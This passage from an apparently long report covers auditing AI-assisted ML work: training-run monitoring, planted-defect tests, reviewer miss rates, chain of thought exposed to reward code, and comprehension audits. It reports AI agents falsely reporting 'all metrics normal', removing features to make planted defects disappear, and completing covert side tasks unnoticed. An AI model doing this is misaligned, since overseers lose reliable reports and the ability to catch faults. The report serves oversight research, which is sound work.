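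The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers noticed that when this happened, the loss scale (a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero) tended to crash to 0 and the outputs of the model's final layer tended to spike. They therefore restarted with a lower learning rate from a checkpoint at which the loss scale was still healthy and after which the final layer's outputs would shrink. Some other fixes failed. For example, they switched to a simpler optimiser (the method that turns gradients into adjustments), but progress stalled and they switched back.

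Marin's run of a 32-billion-parameter model had a problem that was harder to diagnose. Its loss began to spike repeatedly at around step 70,000. According to Marin's working log, the team first thought the run was fine because the loss recovered within a fairly small number of steps and the model was far ahead of the team's other models for the same amount of computing. Marin also notes in the log that the training data and batch size were different, so the comparison with other models was weaker evidence than it looked.

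The team then tightened the limit on gradients, skipped unusual steps, rebuilt the optimiser's internal state and tried a different optimiser. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), none of this helped, and the model needed a change to its architecture. The team had noticed that unusually large updates to the model always came before the loss spikes. These updates were a real warning sign, but limiting them didn't fix the problem. An agent that noticed the same pattern could wrongly report that it had found the cause.

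### Defects in monitoring

A monitoring defect is a mistake in how the person or agent watching a training run handled it, whether or not the run had a fault. Faults in the run itself, such as a broken machine or a loss spike, are not monitoring defects.

| Monitoring defect | Example | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed anomaly | The loss on computer code rises for two days while the overall loss falls, and the agent does nothing. | Replay the raw measurements |
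| Wrong diagnosis | The agent blames a faulty machine for spikes that continue after it replaces the machine. | Compare the diagnosis with what happened next |
| Harmful intervention | The agent restarts the run but resets its position in the data, so the model trains on the same text twice. | Compare the state before and after the restart |
| Unrecorded intervention | The agent lowers the learning rate and doesn't mention it. | Compare the settings saved with successive checkpoints |
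| False report that all is well | The agent writes "all metrics normal" without having opened the memory chart. | Compare the notes with the log of what the agent read |

A single mistake can fit two rows. For example, an agent might overlook a drift and then report that all is well. Auditors could count this as one defect, labeling it a false report if the agent hadn't checked or had seen evidence to the contrary, and a missed anomaly otherwise.

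A failed fix isn't necessarily a defect. Marin's team tried several reasonable remedies before finding one that worked, and an auditor who knows which one worked could unfairly mark each earlier attempt as a misdiagnosis. A fairer test is whether the evidence available at the time contradicted the diagnosis, or whether the agent skipped an obvious check.

### Sampling hours instead of runs

Suppose an agent monitors a 60-day training run. The auditors divide it into 720 two-hour windows. In 60 of the windows, an alert went off or somebody intervened, and the auditors examine all of these. They then draw 60 of the 660 quiet windows at random, so each sampled window represents 11 quiet ones.

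| Windows | Total | Examined | With a monitoring defect | Estimate for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert or intervention | 60 | 60 | 9 | 9 |
| Quiet | 660 | 60 | 3 | 33 |

An estimated 42 windows, or about 6% of the run, were defective. Auditors who examined only the alerts and interventions would have found nine. OpenAI's 79% success rate for checks on training runs covers tasks that researchers gave to agents, so it is also a poor guide to the quiet hours between them.

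Auditors should define the windows by clock time, not by training steps. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculates that useful computing filled only 52% to 59% of that run's duration. Much of the rest presumably went to failures, repairs and repeated steps, when monitoring matters most, and a sample of training steps could miss many of those hours. Auditors should take the list of interventions from system logs, because they would otherwise put windows with unrecorded interventions in the quiet group.

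For each window, an auditor first replays the raw measurements without seeing the agent's notes or any later data, and writes down what looks abnormal and what to do about it. The auditor then compares this assessment with the agent's notes, and finally looks at the rest of the run to find out who was right. Some drifts are too slow to see in two hours, so the replay should include the preceding days at lower resolution. At half an hour per window, the 120 windows would take 60 hours.

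Because only three defects were found in 60 quiet windows, the true total for the quiet group could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 92. The 33 windows may also contain far fewer than 33 separate mistakes, since a single drift that the agent overlooked for 66 hours would fill 33 windows in a row. Auditors should therefore trace each finding to its beginning and end, and report both the number of separate defects and the hours they lasted. The sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one window from a 66-hour drift, but only a 9% chance of including a mistake confined to one quiet window.

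Randomly sampled windows from one run give a fair estimate of the agent's reliability in that run. They aren't independent evidence about its reliability in general, because they share a model, a cluster, a dataset and a set of instructions, and the next run might have a problem that this one never had. If windows in the same run have a correlation of 0.1, 60 windows from one run provide about as much information about runs in general as nine independent windows, while ten windows from each of six runs provide about as much as 32. A company with only two large runs a year could add medium-sized runs to the sample, though they may not fail in the same ways.

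### The debugging flag that crashed training jobs

A routine upgrade at Anthropic caused an obvious fault when it crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag that triggered the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says the investigation took two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

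The diagnosis seems sound because Claude could reproduce the crash. An auditor would still check whether any jobs had run with the flag without crashing, and whether the flag had changed their results. The auditor would also check that Claude had recorded every setting it changed on live jobs and restored the ones that hadn't caused the crash.

Anthropic doesn't say who or what wrote the upgrade or set the flag, so the fault itself can't count as a defect in AI-generated work. The company also chose this incident to illustrate how well Claude handles difficult tasks. The incident shows that Claude can diagnose such a fault quickly, but not how often its diagnoses are right.

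### Model reasoning that reward code could read

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program called reward code scores each attempt, or episode. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers who want to use this reasoning to spot bad intentions try to hide it from the reward code, because the model may otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

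Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The blogger thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 too. He also lists version 4.5 as affected, which Anthropic's update does not.

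Anthropic says it identified errors in its training and other processes while developing Mythos Preview, but gives no date for the discovery. It had published the system card for Opus 4.6 in February, so an affected model had been out for about two months before the disclosure. An audit would probably record the discovery stage for Opus 4.6 as "after production use began", but the public record isn't enough to confirm this. Anthropic also doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code.

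Before a training run, the company looked for tasks that a model could cheat on and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, and during the run it monitored the episodes. In a test of one key part of that monitoring, about 90% of the cheating methods triggered detections often enough to count as a severe issue. That is a good result for detecting cheating, but it is little evidence that the monitoring would catch faults in the reward code's inputs, because an episode can look normal even when the reward code receives text it shouldn't.

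The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that checking exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would likely have revealed the error. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of drawing none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000, which supports the claim. However, the checker would have to know that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be in the reward code's input, and Redwood Research thinks miscommunication about that may have been part of the problem.

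An earlier, separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. A check of 100 episodes would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one, and auditors would have needed to check about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance. These samples were concentrated near the end of training, so Redwood Research thinks they could still have influenced the model's behaviour. It suggests extra checks on such influential stages, which auditors could treat as a separate stratum.

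Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test in which a program takes a random episode, changes only the reasoning, and runs the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward code must be reading the reasoning. This test could cover far more episodes than a person could read. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These estimates are rough, since it describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

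### Why late discovery costs more

The OPT-175B logbook puts the cost of leaving the machines idle at $2,500 an hour. At that price, if a fault damages the model, going back to a clean checkpoint wastes about $5,000 of computing if the engineers notice after two hours, and $1.8 million if they notice after 30 days. They also need to have kept a checkpoint that old. Meta's team lost some early runs this way because it discovered only later a bug in the code that divided the model's calculations among processors.

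If a fault is found after a model is finished, the developer has to retrain the model from a point before the fault or use it as it is. Opus 4.7 came out after Anthropic had disclosed the reasoning error, and its training still contained the error, as thezvi had expected given the timing. Anthropic judged that the errors it found posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

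Late discovery also makes the harm hard to measure. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. On one test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The error may have contributed to the increase, or the model may have been more capable. The cleanest test would be to train a second copy without the error and compare the two, but that could cost as much as the repair.

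The effects can also spread to later models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from previous models, which had learned from even earlier ones. Redwood Research warns that a model trained on such transcripts could partly inherit reasoning that hides what its predecessor was doing. For each serious fault in a training run, auditors should record when it began, when someone noticed it, which checkpoint was the last clean one, and which later models learned from the affected model's output.

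## Testing the reviewers: planted defects and comprehension audits

A company can test its reviewers by planting a known defect in a piece of work and seeing whether they notice it. Redwood Research's proposed test for reward code is similar, in that it changes only the model's reasoning and checks whether the score changes. The company can also ask the people responsible for the work to explain it, since people who don't understand a change are unlikely to spot what is wrong with it.

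### Planted defects

The company takes real changes that are probably sound and inserts one defect into each. It records where the defects are, sends the changes through ordinary review without marking them, and counts how many defects the reviewers report. It removes the defects before anyone merges or relies on the work, so they do no harm. To test the monitoring of a training run, it can add a slow drift to a copy of the measurements instead of disturbing the run.

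The test also needs code changes with no planted defect, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every defect. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and left five others sound. For each defect, she first wrote an automatic check and confirmed that it detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original. When AI agents reviewed the sound pull requests on their own, they usually edited the code anyway.

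Auditors can use the share of planted defects they catch to correct their estimate of how many real defects are present. In the worked audit, two auditors read 300 high-risk pull requests and found 12 serious escaped defects. Suppose the lab had also given them 40 pull requests with one planted defect each, and at least one auditor had noticed the defect in 24. Their joint sensitivity would be 60%, so the 12 natural defects they found would imply a total of about 12/0.6, or 20. For all 2,000 high-risk requests, the estimate would rise from 80 to about 133. With only 40 planted defects, the sensitivity could plausibly range from 45% to 74%, so 12 findings could mean anywhere from 16 to 27 defects in the sample.

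Comparing the two auditors' findings by capture–recapture gave an estimate of only 13 defects. Planted defects can reveal blind spots that the auditors share, but only if someone thinks to plant the kind that both auditors miss.

The correction also assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones. They may be easier, since people who invent defects tend to choose textbook mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. Its detection rate for bugs that took domain knowledge to recognise ranged from 0% to 100%.

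Planted defects may also be harder than natural ones. Many of Wynter's planted defects broke project rules that aren't visible in the code, such as which part of a program may depend on which. Working alone, her agents repaired visible defects in at least 14 of 15 runs, but repaired violations of these rules in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model. A natural defect may come with clues that a planted one lacks, such as a failed test or an awkward explanation from the author.

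Copying real defects from the company's records makes the test more realistic, but defects that reviewers once caught will be easier to catch than average, and those that once escaped will be harder. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. A test with equal numbers of each would give a sensitivity of 60%, but the reviewers' sensitivity to natural defects would be only 42% if four in five of those resemble the second group. The company should therefore report sensitivity by type of defect and treat any overall figure as rough.

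An audit can show when planted defects are too easy to find. In the high-risk sample, ordinary review caught 28 serious defects and the auditors found 12 more, so ordinary review caught at most 70% of the natural serious defects there. If the same reviewers catch 90% of the planted defects, those are almost certainly easier to find.

Reviewers should know that the company plants defects, but not where or when. This will probably make them more careful, which is fine as long as the planting continues. A one-off test with a warning would only show how people review during a test. Defects planted to imitate accidental mistakes don't show whether reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage, since a saboteur could choose the kind of defect that reviewers miss.

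### How much human reviewers miss

Before AI wrote much code, researchers learned about missed defects mostly from project records. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. The researchers found the successes by searching review comments for 105 security-related words, and the failures by tracing fixed bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The counts can't be combined into a detection rate of 58% (516 of 890), because they collected the two groups separately and neither group includes defects that nobody has noticed.

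The comparison is more useful for showing which defects reviewers miss. Reviewers were better at catching defects they could recognise from a few lines, such as a miscalculated buffer size, than those that required running the code or understanding a larger part of the system. They were also more likely to miss a defect when the change touched many directories.

Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Experienced reviewers may get the hardest changes or have the least time for each, so this doesn't show that experience makes people worse at reviewing. But it suggests that a company shouldn't assume its senior reviewers catch everything.

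Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on human approval. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

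Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, which approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

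The announcement also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The planted command is stronger evidence of carelessness because the right answer was known.

The experiment is limited evidence about code review. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Judging a one-line command in the middle of a task is also different from reading a pull request, so 13.6% isn't an estimate of the share of code defects that reviewers catch. Anthropic was promoting the classifier and doesn't report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same sessions. Still, the testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and a company that counted approvals as oversight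 would have counted all of these approvals.

Time spent is another unreliable sign of careful review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked software engineers' eyes while they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. The engineers looked at the labelled code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly. Some changed their strategy, for instance by using the prompt behind the code to guide their review. A retrospective that records only minutes per review could therefore show an improvement when reviewers are no more thorough.

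### How much AI reviewers miss

CR-Bench, whose severity labels underrate some defects in research code, gives AI reviewers real pull requests that each introduced a known defect. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) published the first results in March and tested more models in CR-Bench-v2 in November. Each model reviewed 174 pull requests in two ways, either reading the change once or criticising its own review and looking for defects it had missed. Other models then judged whether each comment identified the known defect, made some other valid point, or was noise.

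| AI reviewer | Known defects found, March | Useful comments, March | Known defects found, November | Useful comments, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one reading | 27% | 84% | 29% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2, with self-criticism | 33% | 66% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini, one reading | 18% | 74% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5-mini, with self-criticism | 28% | 48% | 34% | 73% |

In March, models found more defects with self-criticism but produced much more noise. Over half of GPT-5-mini's comments were noise. In November, every model found more defects and produced less noise with self-criticism, so the trade-off may depend on details such as the prompts.

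The rate of false alarms is very uncertain. In March, only 3% to 5% of comments identified the known defect, but many of the others may have described real defects that the benchmark doesn't label. In November, three AI judges rated the same comments. One rated 96% of GPT-5-mini's comments from a single reading as useful, while another rated only 37% as useful. A company that relied on one judge could therefore reach a very different conclusion about the reviewer depending on which judge it used.

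Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. The judges considered 78% of its comments useful on average, but it found only 8% of the known defects. Developers could easily like such a tool and overestimate how much it protects them.

Every defect in the benchmark was in code that the project had merged, so the original human reviewers missed all of them. An AI that finds a third of these may catch a larger share of ordinary defects, and could add a lot to human review. The benchmark leaves out the defects that people caught, so its results don't show whether people or AI are better reviewers. Current AI reviewers probably find more than the tested models, which are older than the leading ones of late 2026 and could neither run code nor use tools.

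With self-criticism, the two GPT-5 models found 46% and 49% of high-severity defects in November, compared with 27% and 26% of medium-severity ones. The two weaker models showed no clear difference. Finding severe defects more often is useful, but it makes defects look more severe overall than they are. If a set of changes contained 20 high-severity and 40 medium-severity defects, an AI auditor with GPT-5.2's rates would find about 9 high-severity and 11 medium-severity ones. Nearly half of its findings would be high-severity, when the true share is a third. The company should correct for missed defects separately at each severity grade.

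AI could also help an audit by grading findings. To test this, Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers independently label 60 AI review comments as identifying the known defect, making another valid point, or being noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 72% of them. Pairs of experts agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments, so no grader could have agreed with all three experts on every comment.

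The researchers then used the Alternative Annotator Test, which leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well the model and that expert agree with the other two. The test gives the model a head start to account for the time and money it saves. With a head start of 0.2 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, the model beat none of the three experts. It beat two with a head start of 0.3 and all three with 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the model can justifiably replace an individual expert if the head start is at least 0.3.

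That conclusion depends heavily on how much accuracy a company is willing to give up for a cheaper grader. An audit that grades a few dozen serious defects can afford human graders, so it has little reason to allow such a large margin in the model's favour. The test also only covered labelling existing comments, so it doesn't show that a model can replace the person who searches for defects.

### Errors that AI authors and AI auditors share

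Using several weak AI reviewers helps only if they find different defects. If each of three reviewers independently finds a third of the defects, together they will find about 70%, but if they all find the same third, the second and third reviewers add nothing. Copies of the same model, or models trained on similar data, are likely to find mostly the same defects within some categories.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a Claude model caught every textbook bug in code written by a model of the same family, so a shared origin does no harm when the mistake is well known. For bugs that required knowledge of the field, the researchers also used a panel of four models from three families. Detection rates again ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. A reviewer from another family can therefore help, but the study tested too few functions, with one bug each, to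 show how much.

People and AI can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, or about 15%. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, they refused only six, or 5%. Using the testers alongside the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

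A large advantage of AI auditors is that they will read what people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the AI reviewers opened the papers' code and found errors, including leaked data. One scientist said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, and that the paper's core data were basically wrong if the AI was right. These are individual successes and not a detection rate, but the defects in many data analyses are in code that nobody reads.

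Another scientist in that study checked an AI reviewer's claim with Claude Code. This is quick and may be the only practical way to check a long program, but if the two models share a misunderstanding, the check will confirm the mistake. Research on AI reviewers has the same weakness. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models tested and also helped classify the reviews, and no person checked those classifications.

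Planted defects can help a company choose an AI auditor, but defects that people invent may not test the blind spots that the auditor shares with the agent that wrote the code. For example, an AI auditor could find every off-by-one error that engineers plant and still overlook the leaked maths problems for the same reason the agent did. A better test would use mistakes that the company's own agents have made and that somebody later found by other means, such as rerunning an experiment.

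Giving the auditor more information may help more than adding another model. In Wynter's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an acceptable repair in 46% of runs when working alone and in 90% when a commercial checker identified which project rule the code broke and where. Wynter's company sells the checker and she planted the defects herself, so it isn't surprising that the checker detected all 31. But the improvement suggests that the model could repair most of the defects once they were identified.

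The study also shows why auditors shouldn't count a defect as repaired just because it is gone. In 44 of 125 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 working alone got rid of the planted defects by removing the new feature, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the work that AI does for them. Each test covers a whole contribution, such as a completed experiment or a new training recipe, which may consist of hundreds of commits and many pull requests. The person who directed the work and accepted the result must be able to explain it, however much of it AI did.

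Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team merging three times as much code as before while its reviewers leave fewer comments per line. Auditors need to report the results for these two groups separately, as they do for defects found in a targeted search.

The auditors prepare by studying the code, the results and the history of decisions. They then call in the people responsible, at short notice so that nobody has time to learn the work beforehand. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. They need to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and to know the findings well. They don't need to know why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully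 understands that. It is enough if at least one participant can answer each important question.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate understanding of everything the auditors examined | At most, optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a departed colleague | The team must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A significant gap in an important part, or a general pattern of gaps | A pause until auditors verify that the team has closed the gap |

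After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use. A team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals should not be punished, because staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide what they don't know.

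In one of the paper's two invented cases, a program trains many versions of a model and promotes the best one for other teams to use. The team lead explains the design well. When asked what happens to a run that stops early, he says the program excludes it, but a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one has. The team fails the audit even though every pull request had been reviewed and every test had passed.

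If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. A company that passed all 17 could still have a failure rate of up to about 16%. Both figures assume that auditors recognise every failure.

Nobody has yet published results from such an audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. If the auditors found no gaps, the company couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were bad at detecting ignorance. It could test the auditors, much as planted defects test reviewers, by having them question a few volunteers who had read only a summary of the work.

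### Comments per line in open-source projects

In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues analysed, comments per thousand changed lines fell from about four in early 2024 to fewer than two in June 2026. Multiplying the published comment rates by the published amounts of code gives a much smaller decline per reviewed pull request, from about 1.4 comments to 1.1, with or without traceable AI use. Most of the decline per line therefore comes from larger pull requests, whose average size grew from about 370 changed lines to about 770 with traceable AI use and 600 without. The line counts include generated files, which few people would read closely. Reviewers are probably examining a smaller share of the code, but these figures don't show that they have become careless.

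Lack of review is clearest among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. In June 2026, people reviewed 20% of these accounts' merged pull requests, down from about half in early 2024. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and didn't determine how much of the code AI wrote.

### Understanding is not correctness

Bodkin and colleagues object that oversight retrospectives identify problems late and set no threshold for action. A comprehension audit can show that a team no longer understands its work, even before any defect has done harm, and a failing grade triggers a pause the company agreed to in advance.

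However, people can understand their work and still be wrong. The paper's other invented case concerns an engineer who sees a six-point swing in a benchmark score, reruns the test with different settings, gets a normal result and reports only that. He can describe what he did and which causes he considered, but he can't justify leaving out the first run. The auditors pass him with recommendations, because the audit tests only understanding and his error was one of scientific judgement. An auditor looking for defects would probably record an unsupported conclusion, and might rate it severe if the score decided a release.

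Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate a team's understanding of its code from whether the code is correct, so that a failing grade has one clear meaning. A company could therefore pass every comprehension audit while its defect rate rose. A team could also fail a comprehension audit because it understands nothing about code that happens to be correct. A company needs both comprehension and defect audits to know which problem it has.

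### Setting a threshold for action

A company can also set a threshold for a defect measure, as factories do in acceptance sampling. Planted defects suit this best because the company knows the result as soon as the review ends. For example, it could decide in advance to require extra review before merging AI-written training code whenever reviewers catch fewer than 20 of 40 planted defects. Reviewers who catch 60% of such defects on average would trigger the rule by chance about 7% of the time, and reviewers who catch 40% on average would trigger it about 87% of the time.

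The right threshold for reviewers' sensitivity depends on how many escaped defects the company can tolerate. If its agents produce 160 serious defects a quarter and it can tolerate 40 escaping, reviewers must catch 75%. If output doubles and the agents make mistakes at the same rate, reviewers must catch 87.5%. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too lenient as output grows.

A precise threshold can also draw attention away from the risk it represents. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which an AI researcher objected that the more concrete a red line for automated research is, the less it relates to the danger. Reviewers could learn to recognise planted defects, and teams could rehearse for oral examinations. The company can make this harder by changing the defects each quarter and letting outsiders choose them. It should also decide beforehand who can order a pause and who can lift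 it, because people running a delayed project can usually find a reason to dismiss the quarter's result.
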